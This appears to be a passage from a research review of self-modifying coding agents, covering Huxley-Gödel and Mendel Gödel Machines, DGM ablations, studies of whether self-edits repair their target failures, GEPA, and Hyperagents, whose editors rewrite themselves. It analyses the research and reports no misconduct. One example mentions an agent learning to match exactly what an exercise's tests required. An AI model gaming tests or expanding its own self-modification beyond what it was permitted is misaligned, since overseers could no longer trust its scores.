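DGM and SICA both assume that a high-scoring agent is a good one to edit. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is often wrong. A high-scoring agent may have been lucky on its tests, or its workflow may have become so intricate that almost any change breaks it. A mediocre agent with simple code and one sound new tool could be a much better starting point.

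HGM therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is the expected quality of the best agent that its clade will contain when the run ends:

CMP(a) = E[ U(best agent in the clade of a at the end) ]

where U is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody can know this value during a run, so HGM estimates it by pooling all test results in the clade so far:

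estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Own score | Clade total | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60% | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| A's first child | 7 | 35% | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| A's second child | 8 | 40% | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| B | 9 | 45% | 31 of 60 | 52% |
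| B's first child | 11 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| B's second child | 11 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |

A greedy search would edit A again, although both earlier edits of A made it worse. DGM's rule also ranks A above B, because each has two children and the rule therefore divides both weights by three. HGM ranks A below B and both of B's children.

To choose which agent to edit, HGM draws a random success rate for each agent that fits its clade's results, and picks the agent with the highest draw. If a clade has had few tests, the range of plausible rates is wide, so its agent sometimes gets the highest draw even when another agent has a higher estimate. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

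The estimate is an average, but the definition concerns the best agent, so a clade with one excellent agent and many failures could look worse than it is. HGM partly corrects for this by giving more tests to agents that are doing well, which increases their share of the pooled total. It can do this because each step either creates a child or tests one existing agent on one more task, so a child that fails its first few tasks doesn't use up a full set of tests.

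Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses none of the budget, and that every edit uses one unit of it. Because the theorem concerns the true CMP, it doesn't establish how good the estimate is.

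### How well the clade estimate works

To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared each method's rating of an agent with the best score among that agent's descendants in the finished family trees. They removed the branch containing that best descendant from HGM's estimate, which would otherwise have included that descendant's own results. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match. The weighted figures give more weight to ratings based on more tests.

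| Benchmark and weighting | HGM | DGM | SICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

An agent's own score is evidently a weak guide to how well its descendants will do. HGM's estimate is better in every row, but its lead on SWE-bench is small without the weighting. The three methods also produced different trees, so their scores are for different agents. Some of HGM's correlation may also be due to luck, because it makes more edits in clades it rates highly, and the best of many descendants will tend to beat the best of a few by chance alone.

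Wang and colleagues then gave all three methods the same starting agent and 800 task attempts. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen coding model made the edits and a smaller one solved the tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU hours | Polyglot subset | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
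| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over DGM is two tasks on each benchmark, which is well within chance. SICA's SWE-bench run kept hitting an error after 360 attempts, when its prompts outgrew the model's context window. The small budget may also have hurt DGM's results, since its original run used roughly three times as many attempts. HGM's saving in CPU hours is much clearer. It comes at least partly from running edits and tests in parallel without waiting for a whole batch to finish, so it would be useful even if the clade estimate were no better than a plain score.

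A larger HGM run used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 attempts. The score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, above the best human-designed scaffold with that model on the public ranking. Wang and colleagues tested the evolved scaffold on the 207 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that are not in Verified. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a human-designed scaffold. The margin over SWE-agent is a single task, so the paper's description, "human-level", is about right, though this is a fairly modest result for 8,000 attempts.

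### MGM: edits based on comparisons

DGM and HGM both show the editor one failed task at a time. A single failure can mislead the editor, because its cause may have nothing to do with the agent's general design. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's search but gives the editor comparisons from the archive, which need no extra tests. In 45% of edits, when the archive allows it, the editor reads logs of the same agent on two tasks and looks for a recurring weakness. In another 45%, it reads logs of two agents from different lineages on the same task. If only one of them solved it, the editor tries to carry over what worked to the other. The remaining 10% of edits use a single failure.

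In one example, two early agents failed a chess exercise in JavaScript. A descendant of one of them solved it after learning to match exactly what the tests required, including function names and error messages. MGM then gave that agent's log to the editor of a separate lineage, and the next agent in that lineage also solved the exercise. Liu and colleagues state that agents had no access to private test cases, so the tests the descendant learned to match were presumably those that came with the exercise.

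A simple model explains why comparisons might help. Imagine a scaffold with L = 100 parts, where each task needs k = 5 of them to work. If one part is faulty, a failed task narrows the search to five suspects, and a random guess is right 20% of the time. If two tasks fail because of the same part, the expected number of parts they share is

1 + (k − 1)²/(L − 1) = 1 + 16/99 ≈ 1.16

and a guess among the shared parts is right at least 86% of the time. Everything depends on the two failures having the same cause, which the editor can't know in advance. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which MGM beat HGM, but the advantage of comparisons was an input to them. When they set it to zero, MGM behaved like HGM.

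The real runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, with 200 task attempts and 24 edits for each method. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3%, HGM's best agent 73.3% and MGM's 78.3%. On the Polyglot subset, the scores in the same order were 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%. MGM's Polyglot agent then solved 210 of the full 225 exercises, or 93.3%, so its score did not fall on the larger set, unlike DGM's.

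The Polyglot scaffolds also differed on new benchmarks. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the starting agent scored 16.7%, HGM's scaffold 13.3% and MGM's 26.7%. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, they scored 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0%, respectively. In this run, almost none of HGM's 27-point gain on Polyglot carried over to these two benchmarks.

### A larger model that gained less

Liu and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model specialised for coding. It has 80 billion parameters, compared with 35 billion for the model in the first experiment, though both use only about 3 billion at a time. The starting agent scored 33.3%, which HGM raised to 40.0% and MGM to 41.7%.

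Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the coding model's weaker diagnosis. It can write a change but is worse at working out which change the scaffold needs. It also scores lower on tests of general reasoning, with 70% against 91% on one mathematics competition. This explanation is plausible and fits DGM's use of o1 for diagnosis. But MGM gained 8 points with the coding model and 10 with the other, a difference of one task. The models differed most clearly in their starting scores, before any self-modification. The experiment does show that size and specialisation in coding are poor guides to the final result, and that a model can have far more room to improve without improving faster.

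### What happens when parts of the search are removed

Zhang and colleagues compared DGM with three reduced versions to find out which of its parts mattered. The last column gives the share of child agents that could still edit code in the SWE-bench runs.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot selection tasks | Working children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed editor: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
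| Greedy: the search always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| No archive: the search always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

With the starting agent as a fixed editor, the score rose early and then tapered off. This version still achieved about 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks, so most of the improvement did not require the improved agents to make the next improvements, though the rest may have. The starting agent can change a file only by rewriting all of it, so an agent with a text-replacement tool should break its own code less often. That would explain why the full version produced 41 working child agents in 80 rounds and the fixed editor only 26.

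But the full version also had more agents to choose from, and it cost $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with the fixed editor. A fairer test would run the fixed-editor version until it had cost the same amount. Even then, an advantage from better file editing could be a one-time gain, as it was for SICA.

The version without an archive barely improved, but it is a weak baseline because it has to build on its newest working agent even when the last edit made that agent worse. SICA, by contrast, returns to its best agent. The greedy version is a better comparison, and exploring weaker agents gained about 10 points over it on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

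Liu and colleagues removed parts of MGM in the same way and tested each version on Polyglot. The full system scored 93.2%. It scored 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons across lineages. HGM, which has neither, scored 77.9%. Either kind of comparison alone made little difference, but together they added about 15 points. The two may depend on each other, or the full system may have had a lucky run. Each version was run only once, so these results can't show which explanation is right, and Liu and colleagues list the small number of runs among their limitations.

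Zhang and colleagues ran DGM on Polyglot three times, which provides the best evidence on how much runs vary. The final scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. If the reduced versions vary as little, their deficits of 8 to 10 points are probably real. But Zhang and colleagues give only one score for each reduced version, and all of these scores come from the same 50 selection tasks.

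On SWE-bench, each figure for DGM and its reduced versions comes from one run. Repeating the full version, the fixed-editor version and the version without an archive five times each would cost about $210,000. Other researchers have since reanalysed DGM's logs, and in 2026 another group reran DGM and HGM on SWE-bench Pro.

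## Log analysis and controlled edits: do changes repair the failures they target?

DGM's scores show that its best agent improved, but not how. The edits may have fixed the failures that prompted them, or the search may just have kept changes that happened to help. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by analysing DGM's public logs and then running controlled experiments in which small models revised their own instructions or code.

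### Three measurements of an edit

Call the failure that the editor reads about the target, e. Let Y(t) be 1 if the child solves task t and 0 if it doesn't. Directedness is the average, over many edits, of

d = Y(e) − (share of the parent's other failures that the child solves)

An edit might also help with similar tasks. Category-level spread is the average of

c = (share solved among other failures in the target's category) − (share solved among failures in other categories)

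The net score change on N tasks is

Δ = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) / N

Suppose a parent fails 41 of 60 tasks. The child solves the target and 4 of the other 40 tasks the parent failed, so d = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. But it also fails 6 tasks that the parent solved. Although the edit fixed its target, the child solves one fewer task overall, so Δ is −1/60, or −1.7 percentage points.

### Why a random target makes the test fair

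A raw repair rate would mean little, because some failures are near misses that almost any change would fix. DGM avoids this problem by drawing the target at random from the parent's failures. It does this for every edit on Polyglot, and on SWE-bench except when it assigns a general goal written by its designers, such as "solve empty patches". If the choice of target makes no difference to the child, the target is as likely to be fixed as any of the parent's other failures. In the example above, the child solves 5 of the parent's 41 failures, so the chance that the target is among them is 5/41, or 12%. Adding up these chances over all edits gives the number of target repairs expected by chance, without any estimate of how hard each task is.

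The idea comes from a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether exposure to a virus causes bacteria to become resistant or only selects mutants that were already resistant.

DGM edits aren't independent, because the result of one affects which agents the search edits later. He therefore uses a test that works like a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with $1 and in each round bets part of the money that the child will repair its target, at odds set by chances like the 12% above. If the choice of target makes no difference, the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The gambler ended with 15 cents on the DGM logs.

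### The result from DGM's logs

The logs cover the full DGM, the version with a fixed editor, and the version without an archive, each on both benchmarks. An edit was eligible if it targeted a task and the resulting child agent worked and had attempted that task.

| Run | Eligible edits | Targets repaired | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full DGM | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench, fixed editor | 15 | 2 | 1.4 |
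| SWE-bench, no archive | 19 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polyglot, full DGM | 53 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Polyglot, fixed editor | 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Polyglot, no archive | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All runs | 145 | 12 | 16.4 |

The children solved 8.3% of the failures their changes targeted and 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The difference of −3.3 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). In the SWE-bench run that rose to 50%, the children solved none of their 23 targets.

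This result would mean little if the test were too weak to find an effect. He calculates that a version of the test would have detected a 6-point advantage for the target 72% of the time, an 8-point advantage 89% of the time and a 10-point advantage 96% of the time. A 10-point advantage would roughly double the repair rate, so the test would almost certainly have detected edits that were strongly directed at their targets. It could have missed an advantage of a point or two.

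There is also no sign that the edits helped with the target's programming language or project. On Polyglot, children repaired other failures in the target's language 6.0 points more often than failures in other languages, but the gap was almost as large, at 5.4 points, when targets were redrawn at random.

One reason may be that o1 can make the same proposal for different failures. Early in the SWE-bench run, it proposed a tool for changing a range of lines in response to three different failures from two projects. The coding agent that carries out a proposal sees only o1's description of what to build, not the failure itself.

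### General fixes and shared causes

He argues that a test of directedness is fair to DGM, even though Zhang and colleagues asked o1 for general improvements, because even a general edit should repair the failure that prompted it more often than other failures. If an agent failed a task because its conversation grew too long, a tool that summarises the conversation should repair that failure more often than one caused by misreading the bug report.

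This reply has an exception, which He acknowledges. If all the failures have the same cause, removing it helps every failing task equally, and directedness is zero however good the edit is. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes an edit of roughly this kind. The editor had noticed that the agent added its own tests to files that the grading software also changed, which broke the grading. After the edit, the score rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. The editor had found the right cause, but only one of the five tasks it expected to repair was repaired.

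A simplified version of He's mathematical model shows when to expect directedness. Suppose a share p of failures comes from k equally common causes that an edit can remove, and each edit removes one of them completely. If the target has such a cause, the editor identifies it with probability a. Otherwise it removes one of the k causes at random. Expected directedness is then

D = a × p × (1 − 1/k)

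Directedness is zero if edits can't fix the causes of failure (p = 0) or if there is only one cause (k = 1). In DGM's SWE-bench run, about 17% of failures involved an empty patch or an overflowing context, which a scaffold can address. If these two causes were equally common and the only ones edits could fix, a perfect editor would have a directedness of 8.5 points, and one that was right half the time would have about 4. Even 4 points is above the upper end of the measured interval. This argument is rough because edits may have been able to fix other failures too, but it suggests that o1's diagnoses seldom led to edits that fixed the specific problem in the log.

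### Edits break almost as many tasks as they repair

A typical edit in DGM's SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average net change was +1.1 points over 39 edits, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. With the fixed editor, the average was −0.7 points over 24 edits. Single edits vary so much that neither average is clearly different from zero or from the other.

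A newer system with a much stronger model had a similar balance of repairs and breakages. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 improve a scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2. With every edit, the model listed the tasks it expected to repair and the tasks it might break. The paper's baseline rates imply that an average round repaired about 6 of the 89 tasks and broke about 5.

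The editor's predicted repairs came true 33.7% of the time, about five times the 6.5% expected from random guesses. This gap overstates how well the editor targeted its repairs, because the random guesses cover all 89 tasks, including those the agent already solved. Random guesses among only the roughly 20 to 27 tasks the agent was failing would be right about 20% to 30% of the time, so the editor's real advantage was probably small. Its warnings about tasks that an edit might break were right only 11.8% of the time, and it missed almost nine in ten of the tasks that did break.

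Lin and colleagues also found that changes that help on their own can interfere with each other. Added separately to the starting scaffold, the new memory, tools and control code gained 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, or 11.1 in total, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. On hard tasks, the memory alone did better than the complete scaffold, apparently because several components made the agent repeat the same checks and use up its time.

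Breakage can also explain why gains shrink. Suppose the average edit repairs 25% of an agent's failures and breaks 10% of its correct answers, whatever the agent's score. On 100 tasks, an agent that solves 50 gains 12.5 and loses 5, while an agent that solves 80 gains 5 and loses 8. Above about 71 solved tasks, the average edit lowers the score, even though the editor is no worse than before. A search can still make progress by finding better-than-average edits, but edits good enough to raise the score become rarer. This is consistent with the logs of the DGM run, where the average score change fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations.

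### Selection can produce the rise by itself

DGM's score rose by 30 points. This can happen even if the average edit achieves almost nothing, because individual edits differ a great deal and the search can build on the good ones.

Some of the variation is measurement noise, since DGM tests each agent once. In the run without an archive, scores hardly moved, and the changes from parent to child had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If all of this was noise and the full run was about as noisy, the real effects of DGM's edits have a standard deviation of √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points. The full run may have been noisier, and the real effects less varied, because an agent that solves half its tasks probably has more borderline tasks than one that solves a fifth.

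Suppose ten edits have true effects that average zero, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and each is measured with noise of 3.3 points. The measured changes then have a standard deviation of √(6.4² + 3.3²), or about 7.2. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best edit appears to gain 1.54 × 7.2, or about 11 points. On average, 6.4²/7.2², or 79%, of that gain is real, so about 9 points are real and 2 are luck. In the earlier example, every child was only as good as its parent, so the whole gain was luck. The run had 39 measured edits, about enough for four batches of ten. If each batch started from the winner of the one before, the total real gain would be about 35 points.

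DGM spreads its edits over many parents, and gains become harder near the top, so He simulated the whole process. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero, and their effects became smaller as the agent had fewer tasks left to solve. The simulation used DGM's rules for choosing parents and the measured share of children that worked, and it ran 2,000 times for each version.

| SWE-bench run | Median best score in simulation | Range of the middle 90% | Actual best score |
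|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| Fixed editor | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

The simulation's close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because its effect sizes come from the same runs and its range for the full DGM is so wide that a final score of 40% or 60% would also have fitted. The simulation shows that selection is enough to produce the curve, and He says explicitly that this doesn't exclude other causes. The data are also consistent with a positive average effect. The average across 39 edits is +1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the true average could be 3 points, and six such edits in a row would add 18 points.

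The editor has some skill at programming, even though the average effect of its edits was zero. Random changes to a program nearly always break it, but this editor's changes helped about as often as they hurt, sometimes by 10 points. The logs don't show, however, that it used the failure it was given.

### More working children, but no better edits

Zhang and colleagues attributed the full DGM's lead over the fixed-editor version to self-improvement. A narrower explanation from the logs is that the full run produced a larger share of working children. On SWE-bench, that share rose from 43% in the first half of the full run to 55% in the second. In the fixed-editor version, where the starting agent made every edit, it fell from 42% to 23%. The score change from an edit did not grow with the parent's score, so there was no sign that better agents made better edits.

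As its descendants grew more different, the fixed editor apparently became less able to modify them without breaking them, while each agent in the full run could still edit its own code. This advantage of self-editing is real but limited, because the share of working children started at 43% and can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by a factor of at most 2.3.

### A small model rewrites its own instructions

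DGM's logs can't show whether using failures more directly would work better. In He's first experiment, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of instructions. The same model then read one randomly chosen failure, along with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions.

The clean starting version had three sensible lines. The other added three bad rules, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten.

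| Starting instructions | Starting score | Targets repaired | Other failures repaired | Average score change | Children better than parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.4% | 51.9% | 27.4% | −19.0 points | 4 of 27 |
| With bad rules | 53.3% | 60.7% | 24.4% | +5.4 points | 21 of 28 |

Here the edits were clearly directed, by 24 points in one case and 36 in the other. But on average, a rewrite of the clean instructions repaired about 10 answers and broke about 44. More than half of the broken answers failed because the model ran out of space, used the wrong answer format or gave no final answer. Many rewrites had dropped or changed the line that kept responses short and specified their format. More lenient scoring reduced the average loss to 9.8 points.

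With the bad rules in place, many failures had a common cause, and repairs also helped with other questions in the target's category. The model still often misdiagnosed the problem. One bad rule told it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, it blamed the failure on not following the rule. None of the 12 rewrites removed the rule's effect, and two stated the rule more firmly.

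### When repairs carry over to new questions

The second experiment added another small model, Phi-4-mini, scored every edit on 240 held-out questions, and put the rules on answer length and format where the editor couldn't change them. This time the target stayed fixed and the failure shown to the editor varied. For Qwen3-4B, showing the editor the target itself raised the target's repair rate by 20 points (interval 8.5 to 31.8) compared with showing a different failure from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the rise was 7 points (interval −0.6 to +14.0), so the rise may be due to chance.

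Qwen's edits to clean instructions lowered the score on held-out questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points on average. Its edits to instructions with a planted bad rule raised it by 2.2 to 4.4 points. Only the rounding rule was usable this time, because both models ignored rules that contradicted what they knew, such as one saying that a week has six days.

Limiting edits to the right section mattered more than giving Qwen a relevant failure. When Qwen was given a failure from an unrelated category but could change only the arithmetic section, its edits repaired 65% of the held-out questions that the rounding rule had caused it to get wrong. When it was given the same feedback but could rewrite everything, its edits repaired 8%.

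A third setting, studied by He, is closer to a real scaffold. The agent answered questions about a shop's orders by writing programs that used a small library of helper functions, some with planted bugs. Seeing another failure from the same family of questions was as useful as seeing the target failure, because one bug caused many failures. Edits limited to the faulty function gained 11.2 points on held-out questions, compared with 4.4 for complete rewrites. However, He chose which function to edit using knowledge of the bug, which an ordinary editor wouldn't have.

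The agent without planted bugs also improved by 9.8 points with the same kind of help. It had been passing dates in the wrong format and comparing dollars with cents, so natural failures can also share a cause that an edit can remove. He suspects that whether failures share a cause matters more than the editing method, but he did not vary this separately from the other differences between the settings.

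### A tie between simple loops and GEPA

*GEPA* (2025) introduced a method for improving prompts automatically. It tries a prompt on a few examples, shows a model the outputs and feedback, and asks for a better version. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA tests it on more. It chooses which prompts to revise next from a Pareto front, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on every example. Across six tasks, *GEPA* reports an average gain of 6% over a reinforcement-learning method that used up to 35 times as many attempts.

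He compared GEPA with two simple loops, each of which made eight edits and kept an edited version if its score on a separate set of questions didn't fall. One loop rewrote all the instructions, and the other edited one section at a time. GEPA had the same budget as the first loop. Starting from the instructions with the rounding rule, the loops gained 14.5 and 13.3 points on held-out questions and GEPA gained 14.4, all by removing the rule. Starting from the clean instructions, the score changes were +0.4, +0.6 and −0.3 points, in the same order. With eight runs of each loop and four of GEPA per starting point, small differences could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results follow the pattern of a plateau, with almost no improvement beyond removing the one shared fault.

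Other tests of GEPA also find that its results depend heavily on simple factors, such as the answer format and the budget. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a rise from 85.2% to 90.8% on a set of mathematics problems, largely because the new prompt specified the answer format. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs on a small budget, but in only 5% of runs with four times the budget.

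Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, traced one of GEPA's advantages to a single instruction. In sorting bank customers' messages, GEPA scored 66.4% and a plain loop scored 37.2%. GEPA's built-in prompt instructs the model to copy facts from the feedback into the new prompt. When they added a similar sentence to the plain loop, it scored 85.6% and used less than half as many tokens as GEPA. On a translation task whose prompt already listed all the possible answers, the same sentence lowered the score by 6 points.

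### What the editor needs to see

Some experiments suggest that the content of feedback hardly matters. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a prompt optimizer deliberately wrong answers and found no significant drop in performance on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic. They think the optimizer mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step. Their main comparisons had about a 79% chance of detecting a large drop, so they could have missed a moderate one.

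The results are very different when the feedback contains facts that the model can't guess. In one of Yang and Shi's tasks, the model had to send support tickets to queues whose names appeared only in the feedback. Without feedback it scored 0%. With four failures per round, it scored 50.0% when every edit started from the original prompt and 92.5% when each edit built on the best prompt so far. Building on the best prompt kept earlier repairs, so each round could address the failures that remained. But when the model rewrote a short program for reading file sizes, showing it failures in only some formats made it less likely to handle the other formats than showing it no failures at all.

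The form of the evidence also matters. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 improve scaffolds for text classification. Its median candidate scored 34.6% when the agent could read only the code and scores of earlier scaffolds, 34.9% when it could also read written summaries of what had happened, and 50.0% when it had access to the full logs. DGM's coding agent worked from o1's written proposal without the log, which may be one reason its edits were not directed.

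Full logs don't guarantee a good edit. *Harness-R1* (2026) finds that strong models often write scaffold changes that look reasonable but bring unstable gains or losses, and that an editor trained on the results of rerunning the agent does better. According to *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), even the right kind of fix works only if the error is visible, the model can act on it, and the correction carries through to the final answer. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports that repairing an observed failure is easier than learning something from it that helps elsewhere.

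## Tests of whether an improved agent is a better improver

In the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), agents that edited their own code produced a larger share of working child agents than a fixed editor did, but there was no sign that better agents made better edits. An agent can get better at its tasks for many rounds while the process that improves it becomes no more effective.

### Steady and accelerating gains

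Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks and its editor repairs 20% of the remaining failures each round. The first three rounds repair 20, 16 and about 13 tasks, even though the editor's skill hasn't changed. To repair 20 tasks every round, it would have to repair 25% of the remaining failures in the second round, 33% in the third and 50% in the fourth. The editor would therefore have to improve to keep the gains level, and improve even faster to make them grow.

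A fixed editor can produce steady gains for a while. Gains accelerate only if the ability to improve grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this idea precise by defining a recursive gain as one that lets the agent's successor make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Reaching a fixed score more easily isn't enough, because the next improvement may be as hard as before.

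A curve of scores can't show whether an improved agent is a better improver, because each editor in a run works only on the agents that exist at that point. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give an example with two agents that both score zero. Any editor can raise the first agent's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If an early editor works on the first agent and a later editor on the second, the later editor appears eight times as good, although both are equally good.

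The remedy is a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later editor copies of the same agent and the same budget, then compare the results. Among 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues found 26 that claim a better improver. Of these, 23 report some related comparison, but only four report a swap test with equal budgets. One of the four, STOP, scores every improver on the same starting programs, though those programs were small parity solvers rather than agents. DGM includes a run with a fixed editor, but this isn't a swap test because the two editors soon had different agents to work on.

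### Hyperagents: an editor that can rewrite itself

DGM's agents could change their own code, but another model, given a fixed prompt, selected what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its system, DGM-H, combines the agent that solves tasks and the editor into a single program, the hyperagent. The editor can rewrite any part of it, including the editor itself.

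The editable parts include the prompts, the tools, the memory, the number of model calls and the code that reads the model's output. The model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents from the archive stay fixed. That rule is nearly the same as DGM's, except that an agent's selection weight rises most steeply when its score is near the average of the three best agents' scores, instead of near 50%.

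The starting hyperagent solves a task by making one model call and returning the output. Its editor has a shell and a file tool that can already replace a piece of text, so it doesn't have to create the tool that helped DGM so much. The editor also receives the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left. Its instruction is a single sentence that tells it to modify any part of the codebase and doesn't mention raising a score.

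In the main experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet edited the program for 100 rounds while the search scored it on two kinds of task. In paper review, GPT-4o reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robotics task, Claude writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The robot's goal was to walk forward during the search and to raise its torso as high as possible in the final test.

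The table gives the median test score of five runs. The ranges are the reported 95% intervals, which for a median of five runs extend from the lowest score to the highest.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with a fixed editor | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
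| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

DGM-H, the self-editing system, clearly beats the versions with a fixed editor or no archive. It does about as well as the DGM that people adapted to the tasks by hand, since its lead over that system is not statistically significant.

On the Polyglot coding exercises, DGM-H's score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 selection tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The original DGM reached 38.0% and 30.7% with the same models and number of rounds. Letting the editor rewrite itself brought no visible extra gain in coding, the domain for which people had designed DGM's fixed diagnosis.

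### Scores that start at zero

The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review, where guessing should score around 0.5. There are only two possible answers, and the accuracy figures in one agent's notes imply that conferences had accepted about half of the papers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the starting agent failed to give its answer in the required format. They call this an "interface failure" and say that part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

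Most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.71 could therefore come from making the answers readable. A better comparison is the human-written reviewer prompt from AI Scientist-v2, an existing system that writes and reviews research papers. That prompt scores 0.63. DGM-H's median on 100 test papers is a modest 8 points higher, and its worst run is 4 points lower.

The format also affects the comparison with a fixed editor. A median of 0.0 after 100 rounds means that in most runs the starting editor never produced an agent with readable answers that the search went on to select. The comparison mainly shows which systems got past this obstacle, and gives little evidence of how they would have done afterwards. Even the robotics scores may be affected, because they come from the same runs and an agent that failed the first quick check on either task was not fully evaluated on the other.

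Some of the robotics gain is harder to dismiss. The obvious reward function rewards the robot for the height of its torso, which teaches it to stand as tall as possible and scores 0.348. DGM-H's final agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, which is a better solution, while the hand-adapted DGM often got no further than rewards that made it stand.

### Moving an evolved editor to a new task

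To measure the editor separately from the agent it improves, Zhang and colleagues introduce improvement@k, or imp@k. An editor M gets a starting agent A and may produce up to k new agents from A and its descendants, while M itself stays the same:

imp@k = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of A)

A separate validation set determines which new agent counts as the best. *Skill∞* (2026) uses a similar measure. It scores a written guide to improving skills by the average gain of the skills an agent produces with the guide. Both measures treat a rise from 0 to 0.1 as equal to a rise from 0.7 to 0.8, so they are useful only for comparing editors that have the same starting point.

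Zhang and colleagues took one evolved hyperagent from each of the five main runs and gave it the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct. They picked hyperagents whose descendants had improved the most, discounting gains in later generations so that a gain of 0.10 in a grandchild counted as 0.036. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly judges an agent by its descendants.

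The first version of *Hyperagents* moved the whole hyperagent, including its task-solving code. Chen and colleagues therefore did not count the experiment as a swap test, since two agents that both score 0.0 may still differ in how easy they are to improve. A November 2026 revision fixes this by moving each part separately. The table gives imp@50 on 100 test problems for each of the five runs.

| Part taken from the earlier runs | imp@50 in each run | Median |
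|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task-solving code only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Editor only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

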